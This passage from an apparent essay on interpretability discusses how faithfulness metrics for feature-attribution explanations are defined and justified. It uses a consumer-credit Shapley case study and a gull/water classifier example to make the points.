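A faithfulness metric can be described by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to score each comparison, and how to combine the scores. Infidelity, for example, compares the original with randomly perturbed inputs, scores each comparison by the squared error in the explanation's prediction of how much the model's output drops, and averages the scores. On this view, the word "faithful" doesn't determine these choices, so they have to be justified by what the explanation will be used for.

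Shanklin and colleagues use American consumer credit as their case study. A lender that refuses someone a loan must state the principal reasons, and one bank has proposed choosing them by a version of the Shapley value. The researchers find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others unresolved. A legal justification may not help someone looking for a shortcut in an image classifier.

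This account explains well why sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict, but we shouldn't use it to excuse every disagreement between metrics. A metric is unjustified, whatever the explanation is used for, if blurring the map improves its score or if it uses the explainer's own training target as the ground truth.

A list of signed contributions determines part of how we should test it. If water is listed as contributing 1.2 to the gull logit from a baseline of zero, we should set water to zero and measure the size of the drop as well as its rank. The list doesn't determine which other features should be present when we remove water, and that choice can change the drop if the head has interactions between features.
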